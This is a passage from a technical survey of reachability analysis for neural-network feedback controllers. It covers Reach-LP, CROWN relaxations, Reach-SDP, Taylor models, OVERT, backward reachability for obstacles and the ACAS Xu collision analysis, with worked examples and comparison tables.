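| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At five steps, the newest method is about 150 to 170 times as fast as unrolling. Its speedup over the 2023 encoding is very large in the first two steps, where intervals alone suffice, but from the fourth step on it is about 1.3 to 4 times, less than the claimed order of magnitude. In a further test with two and four agents, each controlled by a network with two layers of 8 units, the running time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

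## Bounding the reachable states step by step

Exact verification slows down because each undecided ReLU can double the number of combinations to check. Everett and colleagues' method, Reach-LP, avoids this branching by enclosing the policy between two linear functions. It then computes a box that contains every possible next state and uses that box as the starting set for the next step. For a small network, five steps take a few hundredths of a second. But the boxes are larger than necessary, and the excess tends to grow with each step, so the method can fail to prove a true property.

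The basic version needs a linear transition model with bounded noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + c + ωₜ

yₜ = Cᵀ xₜ + νₜ

Here x is the state, u the action and y the policy's observation. The matrices A, B and C and the vector c are known and may change over time. The process noise ω, such as a gust of wind, disturbs the motion, and the sensor noise ν disturbs the observation. Both have known limits, and the computed boxes account for every noise value within them. The policy u = π(y) is a feed-forward network with ReLUs or smooth activation functions such as tanh.

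### Why bounding the actions first is too loose

The simplest way to bound the next state is to find the range of actions the network can output and apply that whole range to every state. In the running example, x′ = x + u with u = −0.5 max(0, x) and x in [−1, 1], the actions range from −0.5 to 0. Adding any of these actions to any of these states gives a next state in [−1.5, 1]. The actions have the same range on that interval, so the bound after the second step is [−2, 1].

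The lower end keeps falling by 0.5 per step, although no real run ever goes below −1. This happens because the calculation ignores how the policy matches its actions to the state, so it pairs x = −1 with the action −0.5, which the policy takes only at x = 1.

In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) analysed closed loops by first bounding the controller's outputs with interval arithmetic, then passing those bounds to existing tools for differential equations. Because those tools handle nonlinear equations, the environment can be nonlinear too. Everett and colleagues instead keep the link between state and action, which requires bounds that vary with the observation.

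### Two linear functions around the network

Such bounds come from CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the label a classifier gives it.

CROWN starts with single neurons. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If that range lies on one side of 0, the ReLU is already linear. When the range includes the bend, CROWN uses two lines:

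a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

For a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output. Take an output equal to 2h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are neurons in the last hidden layer. To bound the output from above, CROWN replaces h₁ by its upper line, because raising h₁ raises the output. It replaces h₂ by its lower line, because raising h₂ lowers the output. Each line is a linear function of the layer before, so the same substitution can continue until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a pair of linear functions with

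Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α

for every observation y in the chosen region.

Drawing the lines requires the ranges l and u, so CROWN runs this procedure for each layer in turn. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the computation grows only as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### From the policy to the next state

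Reach-LP uses one of the two functions for each action, depending on the sign of the action's coefficient in the equation for the variable being bounded. For an upper bound on a variable of the next state, it uses the upper function if the coefficient is positive, because a larger action then raises the variable. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower function. In a quadrotor model that Everett and colleagues use, the tangent of the roll angle has the coefficient −g in the equation for one horizontal velocity, where g is gravitational acceleration. The upper bound on that velocity is therefore computed with the lower function for the roll.

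The same rule works for any weighted sum of state variables. Write the weights as a row vector r. The sign of each entry of rB selects the function for the corresponding action. The selected functions together form one linear rule, u = Υy + Γ, and substituting it into the transition model gives

r·xₜ₊₁ ≤ M xₜ + n, with M = r(A + BΥCᵀ).

The number n collects everything that doesn't depend on the state, including the worst permitted noise. For each noise component, that is the limit that pushes r·xₜ₊₁ upwards. (The printed formula selects the process noise by the sign of rB, which has one entry per action, while the noise has one entry per state variable. The sign of r is the one that matters.)

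The remaining step is to find the largest value of M xₜ + n over the current set. If the set has flat sides, this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Lower bounds follow in the same way with the two functions swapped.

For a box, no solver is needed. If the box has centre x̊ and extends εₖ on either side in dimension k, the maximum is

M x̊ + Σ εₖ|Mₖ| + n,

because each variable can be moved to whichever end raises the sum. This closed form gives the same sets as the solver. On a two-dimensional test system it cut the time for five steps from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds, and on the quadrotor it cut the time from 2.375 to 0.110 seconds.

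The full procedure for each time step is as follows.

1. Work out which observations the policy could receive, given the current box and the limits on sensor noise.
2. Run CROWN over those observations to get the two linear functions.
3. For each state variable, select functions by sign and compute the largest and smallest next value.
4. Use these values as the sides of the next box.

Each box contains all states reachable from the previous box, so by induction the box at step t contains every state reachable at that step. A verifier can therefore check a reach-avoid property using the boxes instead of the exact reachable sets.

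A box can fit poorly when state variables change together, as position and velocity usually do. Extra directions r add slanted sides and turn the box into a polytope. Everett and colleagues tried shapes with 4, 8 and 35 sides in two dimensions and found that more sides gave tighter sets. Computation time grows linearly with the number of sides.

### The running example

At the first step x lies in [−1, 1], so the ReLU's upper line is 0.5(x + 1). The two ends are equally far from 0, so the rule of Zhang and colleagues gives the lower line slope 1, and the lower line is x. The policy multiplies the ReLU by −0.5, which turns the lines over:

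−0.25(x + 1) ≤ u ≤ −0.5x.

Adding x to each side bounds the next state between 0.75x − 0.25 and 0.5x. The smallest value of the lower bound is −1, at x = −1, and the largest value of the upper bound is 0.5, at x = 1. The new interval is [−1, 0.5], which is exactly the reachable set.

At the second step, x lies in [−1, 0.5]. The positive side is now shorter, so the rule sets the slope to 0. The lower line and the upper bound on the action both become 0, so the next state can be as large as x. The computed interval stays at [−1, 0.5], although the exact set is [−1, 0.25].

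With slope 1, the upper bound on the next state would again be 0.5x, and the second interval would be [−1, 0.25]. Slope 1 leaves more area between the line and the ReLU than slope 0 does, but all of it is on the negative side, where it has no effect on that upper bound. The area left by slope 0 is all on the positive side and raises the bound on the largest next state. A line that approximates the network well therefore does not always approximate the loop well. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so a verifier could compute the bound for both slopes and keep the smaller.

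Splitting the starting interval at 0 also recovers the exact set. On [−1, 0] the ReLU outputs 0, so x doesn't move. On [0, 1] it outputs x, so x halves at each step. Neither piece needs a relaxation, and their union after two steps is [−1, 0.25].

| Method | After one step | After two steps | Proves x ≥ −1 for two steps? | Proves x < 0.3 after two steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions bounded separately | [−1.5, 1] | [−2, 1] | no | no |
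| Joint bounds, slope 1 then 0 | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] | yes | no |
| Joint bounds, slope 1 twice | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] | yes | yes |
| Start split at 0 | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] | yes | yes |

All four methods prove that x never exceeds 1. None proves the false claim that x is below 0.2 after two steps, since the run from x = 1 ends at 0.25.

If the slope rule keeps choosing 0, the second row of the table never improves. The interval is still [−1, 0.5] after five steps, although the largest reachable state is by then 1/32, or about 0.03.

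Noise changes the calculation very little. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the policy's input lies in [−1.1, 1.1], and one step with slope 1 gives [−1.05, 0.55]. The exact set is [−1, 0.55], so the relaxation extends the lower end by 0.05. With a perfect sensor and a process disturbance of up to 0.1, the step gives [−1.1, 0.6], which is exact.

### Splitting the starting set

The two lines that bound a ReLU are closer together when its input range is shorter, and a range that avoids 0 needs no relaxation. The reachable sets are therefore tighter if we split the starting set into cells, run the procedure on each cell and take the union of the results. The cells are independent, so the method stays sound as long as they cover the starting set.

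The simplest scheme is a uniform grid, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Everett notes that halving every dimension of an n-dimensional set produces 2ⁿ cells, which is 64 for the quadrotor's six state variables and impractical for a system with hundreds. Splitting works best when the state has few dimensions or when only a few of them are uncertain at the start.

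A uniform grid also spends time on cells whose bounds are already tight. Xiang and colleagues used simulations to avoid this, refining only the cells whose computed outputs stuck out beyond the simulated ones. On a robotic-arm model, this needed about 3 per cent of the computation of their earlier method for the same result. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, combined such splitting schemes with different ways of bounding a network, and the later work carried the combination over to closed loops. Their greedy scheme always refines the cell that sticks out furthest:

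1. Simulate many random starts and draw a box around the simulated states at each time step.
2. Compute reachable boxes for the whole starting set.
3. Take the cell whose reachable boxes extend furthest beyond the simulated ones. If they don't extend beyond them at any step, set the cell aside as finished. Otherwise cut it in half and compute reachable boxes for both halves.
4. Repeat until no cells remain or the time runs out, then return the union of the boxes for all finished and unfinished cells.

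The samples only guide the splitting. Every cell, finished or not, has its own sound over-approximation, and together the cells still cover the entire initial set. If the simulations miss an unusual run, the scheme may split in the wrong places and return loose bounds, but those bounds still contain the missed run. The final union must start empty, but the published pseudocode starts it from the boxes for the unsplit set, which would cancel any gain from splitting.

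### Action limits and polynomial dynamics

Actuators have limits, so if a network outputs a thrust of 1.4 and the motor can deliver at most 1, the loop behaves as if the action were 1. This clipping is a nonlinear function. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), the conference version of the work, handled only one limit for each bound. The program raised an error if a bound crossed the other limit, which never happened in the experiments.

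The journal version builds the clipping into the network. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) had already described how to do this with two ReLUs. For limits of −1 and 1 and a requested action v, the first ReLU computes p = max(0, v + 1), the second computes q = max(0, 2 − p), and the final action is 1 − q. With v = 1.4, p is 2.4, q is 0 and the action is 1. With v = −3, p is 0, q is 2 and the action is −1. Values between the limits are unchanged.

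CROWN can then treat the clipped policy as an ordinary network with two more layers. The extra ReLUs reproduce the clipping exactly for any single observation, but relaxing them can loosen the bounds over a set of observations. Everett and colleagues set the slope of these ReLUs' lower bounding lines to 0, since other slopes could produce bounds outside the actuator's limits.

Polynomial terms in the transition model are harder to handle. The policy's two linear functions still apply, but the expression to be maximised over the current set contains products of state variables, and finding its true maximum is NP-hard in general. Everett and colleagues compute an upper bound on it instead.

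The method first rewrites the polynomial with extra variables so that no term multiplies more than two of them. For instance, x³ becomes s·x with the constraint s = x². It then collects all pairwise products of the variables in a matrix. This matrix must have rank one, which makes the problem hard. Dropping the rank condition but still requiring the matrix M to be positive semidefinite (vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v) leaves a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle. The relaxed problem allows every solution the original allowed, so its maximum is at least as large as the original maximum.

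### Working backwards from a target

Sometimes the target is fixed and the task is to find where a run may start. Computing these starting states backwards through a neural network is awkward. A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input, and the weight matrices often have no inverse.

Everett and colleagues get around this by first ignoring the policy. For a given target box, they solve two linear programs per state variable to find a box around all the states from which some permitted action leads to the target. Every state that the policy takes to the target must be in this box. CROWN then bounds the policy over the box between two linear functions, working in the usual forward direction. Finally, the method keeps only the states from which every action between these two functions leads to the target. The policy's action is one of these, so each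 state kept must reach the target.

In the running example, let the permitted actions be −0.5 to 0 and the target [−1, 0.1]. Some permitted action reaches the target from any x in [−1, 0.6]. On this interval the slope rule gives a slope of 0, so CROWN bounds the action between −0.1875(x + 1) and 0. An action of 0 keeps x in the target only if x is at most 0.1, so the method returns [−1, 0.1]. The policy also brings every x between 0.1 and 0.2 into the target by halving it. Splitting the interval at 0 removes the relaxation and gives the true answer, [−1, 0.2].

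The result is thus an under-approximation, which may omit good starting states but never includes a bad one. This is suitable for showing that an agent reaches a goal, but not that it avoids an obstacle, because an omitted state might still lead to a collision. Later methods compute over-approximations for obstacles.

The backward method assumes no noise and perfect observation of the state. Both the proof and the published test cover only one step, and the test used the two-dimensional system described below. When the target was divided coarsely, some of the returned sets were empty, because the bounds on the network were too loose to leave any state from which every allowed action led into the target. Finer divisions, up to 16 × 16, filled most of the gaps, and all simulated runs from the returned sets ended in the target.

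The published algorithm repeats the step to go further back, but the first step returns a union of polytopes, and the formula for the next step requires a box. A box drawn inside the union would be safe, but one drawn around it could contain states that miss the target, which would make the result unsound.

### Speed and tightness on the double integrator

The main comparison uses a double integrator, a standard model of an object that a force pushes along a line. Its state is the object's position and velocity. In each one-second step, the velocity changes by the control input u, and the position changes by the old velocity plus 0.5u. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of five ReLUs. It learned by imitating 2,420 decisions of a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead.

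The baseline was Reach-SDP, in which Hu and colleagues describe a ReLU y = max(0, x) by the constraints y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. The last constraint forces y to be 0 or x. They add constraints that link pairs of neurons, then use a semidefinite program to find the weights on all these constraints that prove the tightest bound. This captures more of the network's behaviour than bounding each neuron between two lines, but the program grows quickly with the size of the network. Their model also has no noise.

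Everett and colleagues calculate error by dividing the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracting 1. An error of 0 would be a perfect match with the simulations.

| Method | How it treats the loop | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | action range from CROWN, then dynamics | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | action range from simulation-guided intervals, then dynamics | 0.888 | 70,218 |
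| Reach-SDP | network and dynamics together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | together, start split | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | network and dynamics together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | together, start split | 0.263 | 34 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP use the same relaxation of the network, but only Reach-LP keeps the link between state and action. Keeping it reduces the error by a factor of about 410 and takes no extra time. CL-SG-IBP, which follows the method of Xiang and colleagues, takes far longer to find the range of actions, and its error is still 44 times that of Reach-LP.

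Reach-LP is about 2,500 times as fast as Reach-SDP, but its bounds are 7.7 times as loose. The paper's caption gives the speed-up as 4,000 times, which doesn't match the runtimes of 0.017 and 42.57 seconds. Splitting the set of initial states into 16 cells makes Reach-LP take about 15 times as long and cuts its error from 1,590 to 34. It is then about 160 times as fast as unsplit Reach-SDP, with a sixth of the error. In his tutorial, Everett credits this split version with the 4,000-fold speed-up and a sevenfold gain in tightness, but those figures are for the unsplit version, which is seven times looser than Reach-SDP.

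Splitting also improves Reach-SDP. When both methods use 16 cells, Reach-LP is again about 2,500 times as fast as Reach-SDP but has 2.8 times the error. Reach-SDP gives the tightest result, but takes eleven minutes.

Part of the speed-up comes from the implementation. In the conference version, which called a solver for every linear program, split Reach-LP took 9.87 seconds and Reach-SDP took 20.31, only about twice as long. Much of the later improvement comes from the closed form, which applies to boxes but not to general polytopes.

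Even the good results have large errors. An error of 34 means that the bound covers 35 times the area of the simulated box, or about six times its length along each side if the excess is the same in both dimensions. The controller pulls every run towards the origin, so the true set becomes small and even a modest excess gives a large ratio. Whether the excess matters depends on how far the true set is from violating the property.

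The conference and journal versions of the paper by Everett and colleagues differ on which methods proved that every run avoids a forbidden region and ends in a goal box after five steps. The conference version reports that every method except unsplit Reach-LP succeeded. The journal version uses a goal box twice as wide in one direction and lists Reach-LP and split Reach-SDP as the successful methods. "Reach-LP" there probably refers to split Reach-LP, since unsplit Reach-LP has the largest error of the four joint methods.

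The gap in running time between Reach-SDP and Reach-LP widens with deeper networks. With ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, and its time appeared to grow exponentially with depth. Reach-LP's time rose only from 0.6 seconds with one layer to 0.74 seconds with ten.

### Larger, noisier and nonlinear systems

The quadrotor's state has three positions and three velocities. Its acceleration depends on the tangents of its pitch and roll angles, and the model keeps its equations linear by treating those tangents as the actions. The controller has two layers of 32 neurons and again imitates a conventional planner. With sensor noise of up to 0.001 and process noise of up to 0.005 in each variable, Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds to compute boxes for 12 steps, which cover 1.2 seconds of flight. The plotted boxes stay close to the simulated positions.

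Those boxes bound a discrete-time approximation of the flight. In each step of a tenth of a second, the model moves the aircraft at the velocity it had at the start of the step and ignores the effect of acceleration on position. At the largest permitted pitch, 20 degrees, a constant acceleration would move it about 0.018 metres further, more than three times the noise limit. The noise term therefore doesn't cover the discretisation error in the worst case, so a proof about the boxes would not automatically hold for continuous flight.

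The largest test used a model of a component of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three actions. Computing the reachable sets took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. No exact method in the previous section handled nearly this many state variables. But Everett and colleagues plot only two of the variables and report neither an error figure nor a verified property, so the test shows that the computation scales but gives little evidence of how useful the bounds are at that size.

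Everett and colleagues test the polynomial extension on one system, the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The force contains a cubic term, −x₁³, where x₁ is the displacement. The computed boxes contain all simulated states for six steps of 0.3 seconds. Everett and colleagues describe the boxes as looser than those for the linear systems, because here the method relaxes the dynamics as well as the network.

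### Where the bounds remain weak

Everett and colleagues list the build-up of error over many steps as the first open problem. Each box encloses the image of a box that was already too large, and a larger box loosens the next relaxation of the network. They suggest computing the set after n steps in one calculation, without intermediate boxes. This would preserve the connections between steps that boxes discard, but the calculation would have to cover n copies of the policy at once.

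The matrices A and B must also be known exactly. Additive noise can represent an unknown push of limited size, but an uncertain entry of A multiplies an uncertain state, and maximising that product is no longer a linear program. A vehicle of unknown mass has this problem in B, because the same force then produces an unknown acceleration.

Another limitation is that the method only covers observations that are a linear function of the state plus bounded noise. Many robots instead process camera or lidar data with a separate perception network, whose errors depend on the scene in ways that no fixed noise limit describes well. Everett and colleagues consider realistic perception models necessary before anyone can use such an analysis on safety-critical systems. They also propose changing the training so that the policy is easier to bound, though their own experiments take the trained network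 as given.

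## Nonlinear dynamics, obstacles and long horizons

Reach-LP, the method of Everett and colleagues, needs a linear transition model with fixed matrices or, in its extended form, a polynomial one. Many simple machines don't fit either form because their equations contain sines or cosines. A car's velocity along a fixed axis is its speed times the cosine of its heading, and the torque of gravity on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle. Other methods can handle such equations by enclosing the state, the equations or the policy in something simpler. Like Reach-LP, they start each step from the previous step's over-approximation, so error can accumulate.

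### Why bounds widen over time

This effect can occur without a neural network. One example is a two-variable state that circles the origin, like the position and velocity of a weight on a frictionless spring in suitable units. The starting set is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began.

A verifier that draws a new box after every step computes a much larger set. After the first step the square stands on its corner, so the box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step turns this larger box, and after eight steps, a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. Each box contains every reachable state, but its corners also contain states that no run reaches, and the verifier treats those as possible starting points for the next step. The factor grows as the steps get shorter. It is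 72 with sixteen steps per turn and approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the step size goes to zero.

A controller that pulls the state inwards counteracts this growth. If each 45-degree step also shrinks the state by 30 per cent, the true set shrinks to 6 per cent of its original width after eight steps, while the box shrinks only to 92 per cent.

The remedy is to skip the intermediate boxes. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of computing a set over several steps. A concrete method solves one step at a time and passes only the resulting box to the next. A symbolic method puts the constraints for several steps into one optimisation problem and draws a box only at the end. In the spring example, eight turns of 45 degrees make a full rotation, so the symbolic method returns the original square.

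A symbolic calculation over n steps needs n copies of the policy and the dynamics, which makes the problem larger. If all the constraints are linear, it is still a linear program and can be solved quickly. If they contain 0/1 variables, each copy can multiply the number of cases. Rober and colleagues therefore also use a hybrid, with one symbolic calculation after every third concrete step. In their test, it gave tighter sets than the concrete method alone, though the sets still loosened over time.

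### Moving the sides of a box

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) works directly with differential equations, and its box changes continuously. For each variable, the lower side of the box must rise no faster than any state on that side, and the upper side must rise at least as fast as any state on it. The method is sound because these conditions prevent a run from crossing any side and leaving the box.

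A box in n dimensions has 2n sides, whose positions are the variables of an ordinary system called the embedding system. Simulating this system once gives a box for every moment. The theorem applies to the system's exact solution, so a strict proof must also bound the numerical solver's errors.

To find how fast each side of the box must move, the method combines interval bounds on the equations with bounds on the policy from CROWN, the linear relaxation that Reach-LP also uses. The result depends on where the policy is bounded. Take a continuous version of the running example, in which x changes at the rate −0.5 max(0, x) and starts in [−1, 1]. Over the whole box, the action ranges from −0.5 to 0. Applying that range to both sides makes the lower side fall by 0.5 per second while the upper side stays at 1. But on the lower side, x is −1 and the action is 0, so that side doesn't have to move.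 On the upper side, the action is −0.5x, so that side falls towards 0. Bounding the policy separately on each side gives the exact reachable set here, but it takes 2n runs of CROWN at every moment instead of one. Jafarpour and colleagues offer both versions and a compromise between them.

Bounding the policy and the environment separately can miss how their effects cancel. Suppose wind pushes a vehicle sideways at a speed d between −1 and 1, where d is part of the state, and the policy steers with exactly −d. The vehicle doesn't move sideways, but separate bounds on d and the action allow a sideways speed of up to 2. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) bound the derivatives of the equations and add up the coefficients before taking the worst case, so the coefficient of d in this example is 1 − 1 =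 0. They ran their method on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

The remaining looseness comes from the box shape. On the frictionless spring, the sides of the box move apart at a rate proportional to the distance between them, so after one full turn the box is 535 times its starting width. Splitting the starting square into four smaller squares makes each box half as wide, but the boxes grow back to the original width in 0.69 seconds, about a ninth of a turn.

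### Polynomials in the starting state

A Taylor model describes the state at time t as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the error. Unlike a box, it keeps the link between each starting state and the state it leads to. On the spring, the position at time t is a cos t + b sin t, where a and b are the starting position and velocity. This is linear in a and b, so the set of possible states can rotate indefinitely without growing.

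A policy's bends and curves have to fit into the polynomial too. In the original running example, the first step takes a start s in [−1, 1] to s − 0.5 max(0, s). A straight line through the ReLU leaves an error, and including it gives

x₁ = 0.75s − 0.125 ± 0.125,

which lies in [−1, 0.75]. A quadratic fits the bend better:

x₁ = 0.75s − 0.25s² − 0.031 ± 0.031.

The error interval is now a quarter as wide, and the next state lies in about [−1.06, 0.5]. The true set is [−1, 0.5]. Both results are sound because the interval covers the approximation error at every starting state, not just the sampled ones.

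Several tools differ mainly in how they convert the policy to this form. According to Bak and Tran, Verisig turns a network with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions) into an equivalent hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with sudden switches. The conversion is possible because the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. Flow*, an existing Taylor-model program, can then analyse the network and vehicle together. ReachNN and its successor ReachNN* fit a polynomial to the network as a whole and bound the fitting error. POLAR carries polynomials through the network layer by layer.

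For smooth networks, such enclosures do more than save time. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is an algorithm that always settles questions about sigmoid and tanh networks if and only if a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s has a positive answer. That problem was still open when the paper was written. ReLU networks don't raise this difficulty, because mixed-integer programming can settle a question about a single pass through such a network.

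A Taylor model is loose because of its error interval. Later steps treat the interval much like a box, so it can grow as described above. Higher-degree polynomials shrink the interval but have many more terms. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 210 terms in six variables and 1,820 in twelve. Jafarpour and colleagues note that such methods capture the interaction between policy and environment but generally scale poorly to large systems.

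### Piecewise-linear bounds on the equations

Mixed-integer programming can't represent a sine, so Akintunde and colleagues verified only an approximation of the pendulum's equations, with no bound on its error. OVERT, a method by Sidrane and colleagues, provides such a bound by enclosing each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones.

As Rober and colleagues explain, OVERT first rewrites the equations so that every nonlinear part has only one input. A product of two variables can be handled this way, for instance, because

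v·c = ¼[(v + c)² − (v − c)²],

which contains only sums and squares. The solver may then choose any value between the lower and upper functions. Since the true value always lies between them, every real run satisfies the constraints, and a proof holds for the original equations. A failing run that the solver finds may use values that the equations never produce, so someone has to replay it.

The gap between the two functions is the main source of looseness, and it shrinks quickly as pieces are added. A straight segment joining two points on a curve, a horizontal distance h apart, differs from the curve by at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For a cosine over a full circle, the error is therefore at most 0.08 with eight equal pieces and 0.02 with sixteen. But the extra pieces add 0/1 variables to those already needed for the policy.

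### Dividing the state space into cells

A verifier can handle runs of unlimited length by dividing the state space into a finite number of small boxes, called cells. It draws an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first might move to the second in one time step, then follows the arrows from the starting cells until no new cells appear. If none of the cells it reaches is unsafe, every run is safe at every step. This is sound as long as every possible move has an arrow.

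The method is loose because an arrow records only which cell a run enters, not where in the cell it lands. Suppose each decision reduces x by 1 per cent and the cells are 0.1 wide. States in the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 move to between 0.495 and 0.594, so the cell has one arrow to itself and another to the cell below. The graph so allows a run to stay in the cell forever, although every real run leaves within 19 steps. If each decision halved x instead, every run would leave the cell at once. A controller that acts more often moves the state less each time, which helps explain why faster controllers are harder to verify this way.

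ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues removed the fixed decision interval for their taxiing aircraft, whose state is its distance from the centre line and its heading. They work cell by cell.

1. Simulate short runs from random states in the cell, and draw a slightly enlarged region around their starting and end points.
2. Fit a linear function to the policy in that region, and add a disturbance that covers the largest difference between the two.
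3. Compute the reachable set for this linear controller with a standard tool.
4. Check that the set never leaves the region during the step. If it does, enlarge the region and start again.
5. Draw arrows to all cells that the final set touches.

The simulations only suggest a region, and the check in step 4 ensures that the linear model was valid throughout. Proving the bound in step 2 for every cell strained existing tools for single networks. (In the printed search procedure, each round replaces the previous cells with their successors. A safety proof needs all the cells found along the way.)

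The number of cells limits the method to few dimensions. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

### Working backwards from an obstacle

All these methods can start from an obstacle instead of the starting set. They then work out which states lead to a collision, and a starting set is safe if it contains none of them.

The backward method of Everett and colleagues under-approximates the states that lead to a goal, so if the target were an obstacle, it could omit a state that leads to a collision. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) keeps the method's first two steps, which find a box of candidate states and bound the policy's actions over that box with CROWN, but changes the last step to handle obstacles. Instead of requiring every action between the two bounds to lead into the target,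 it draws a box around the states from which at least one such action does.

In the running example, let the target be [−1, 0.1]. As shown in the previous section, the goal version returns [−1, 0.1], while the true set of states that arrive in one step is [−1, 0.2]. The obstacle version allows the lowest action, −0.1875(x + 1), and returns about [−1, 0.35]. The goal version leaves out 0.15, although a start there moves to 0.075 and hits the obstacle. The obstacle version includes 0.3, although a start there moves to 0.15 and is safe. The larger set can therefore cause false alarms, but it contains every start that leads to a collision.

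The verifier also needs an operating region that contains every state the system could have been in. An obstacle puts no limit on how fast a vehicle might have approached it, and without one the set of earlier positions could become enormous.

Working backwards helps most when some runs pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other. Rober and colleagues trained a network to steer a robot around a square obstacle at the origin, with starting positions in a small box centred at (−5, 0). Some runs go above the obstacle and others below. Reach-LP, a forward method, encloses both groups in one box that overlaps the obstacle, so its 0.5-second computation failed to prove the robot safe. The backward method proved the same robot safe in 2 seconds.

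Splitting the starting set between the two groups would be hard. The network is continuous, so trajectories that start near the dividing line stay close together for a while. Under the formula the network imitates, a robot exactly on the line slows down and stops one unit in front of the obstacle. The safety of starts near the line depends on this behaviour, and the backward method covers them without locating the line.

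#### How tight the backward sets are

The main comparison again uses the double integrator and measures error by excess area, as in the previous section.

| Method | Treatment of several steps | Seconds | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | one step at a time | 0.855 | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | all steps together | 0.838 | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | one at a time, then a second pass over all steps | 1.425 | 2.97 |

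BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP come from the first paper. The 88 per cent improvement reported in its abstract matches the fall from 24.5 to 2.97. HyBReach-LP removes most of the error without taking longer, because the combined constraints are still linear.

Splitting the box of candidate states into cells also tightens the result. The guided scheme in Rober and colleagues' later work samples states that reach the target and draws a box around them. Since the result must include that box, the scheme splits only outside it, starting with the cells furthest away. It reached its lowest error in 2 seconds, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid had not matched that error after 5 seconds.

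That lowest error is not zero. To compute the states two steps before the obstacle, the method needs bounds on the policy for the last step that hold over the whole one-step set, so it can no longer use the tighter bounds for individual cells. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) therefore also splits the obstacle. Each piece has smaller sets leading to it, so the bounds stay tight at every step. For the same computation time, combining the two kinds of splitting reduced the error nearly tenfold compared with either alone.

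#### A quadrotor and a heading error

The choice of cells greatly affected running time in a test on a linear quadrotor model with six state variables. A uniform grid needed five divisions per variable, or 15,625 cells, and the original implementation took 3,796 seconds. Software improvements reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and guided splitting with at most 750 cells reduced it to 28 seconds.

The first backward set in this test lay entirely inside the obstacle set, so no state outside the obstacle set can ever enter it, and one backward step is enough to prove this for any number of steps. But the obstacle set includes only states with a velocity between −1 and 1 in each direction, so crossing the obstacle's position faster than that wouldn't count as a collision. None of the simulated runs hit the obstacle, but the proof rules out only collisions within those velocity limits.

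For nonlinear equations, the same team combined the backward procedure with OVERT in a method called BReach-MILP. The method represents the policy exactly, so the looseness comes from the bounds on the equations and from the boxes. They applied it to a robot whose policy chooses a speed and a heading, and proved that the robot avoids the obstacle for nine steps.

The backward sets also revealed a flaw in the policy. They extended to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should simply drive away. The policy expressed headings as numbers from 0 to 2π, and both endpoints mean "right". The correct output is near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A continuous network has to pass through π in between, which sends the robot left, into the obstacle. The proof still held because the starting set lay to the left of the obstacle. With headings from −π to π, the flaw would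 have been on that side and made the system unsafe.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran also worked backwards to find the collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype. Their method does the backward calculation only for the aircraft's motion and runs the networks forwards on individual inputs, so it never has to bound a network's output.

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces by relative position, speeds and heading. A collision here means a near miss, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same height.
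2. For each piece, assume one of the five advisories and compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. With the advisory fixed, the motion is linear and reversible, so this calculation is exact.
3. Round the possible earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid point and keep the states for which it really issues that advisory.
4. Repeat from those states. If none remain, the piece is safe. If a state lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the rounded system has a collision.
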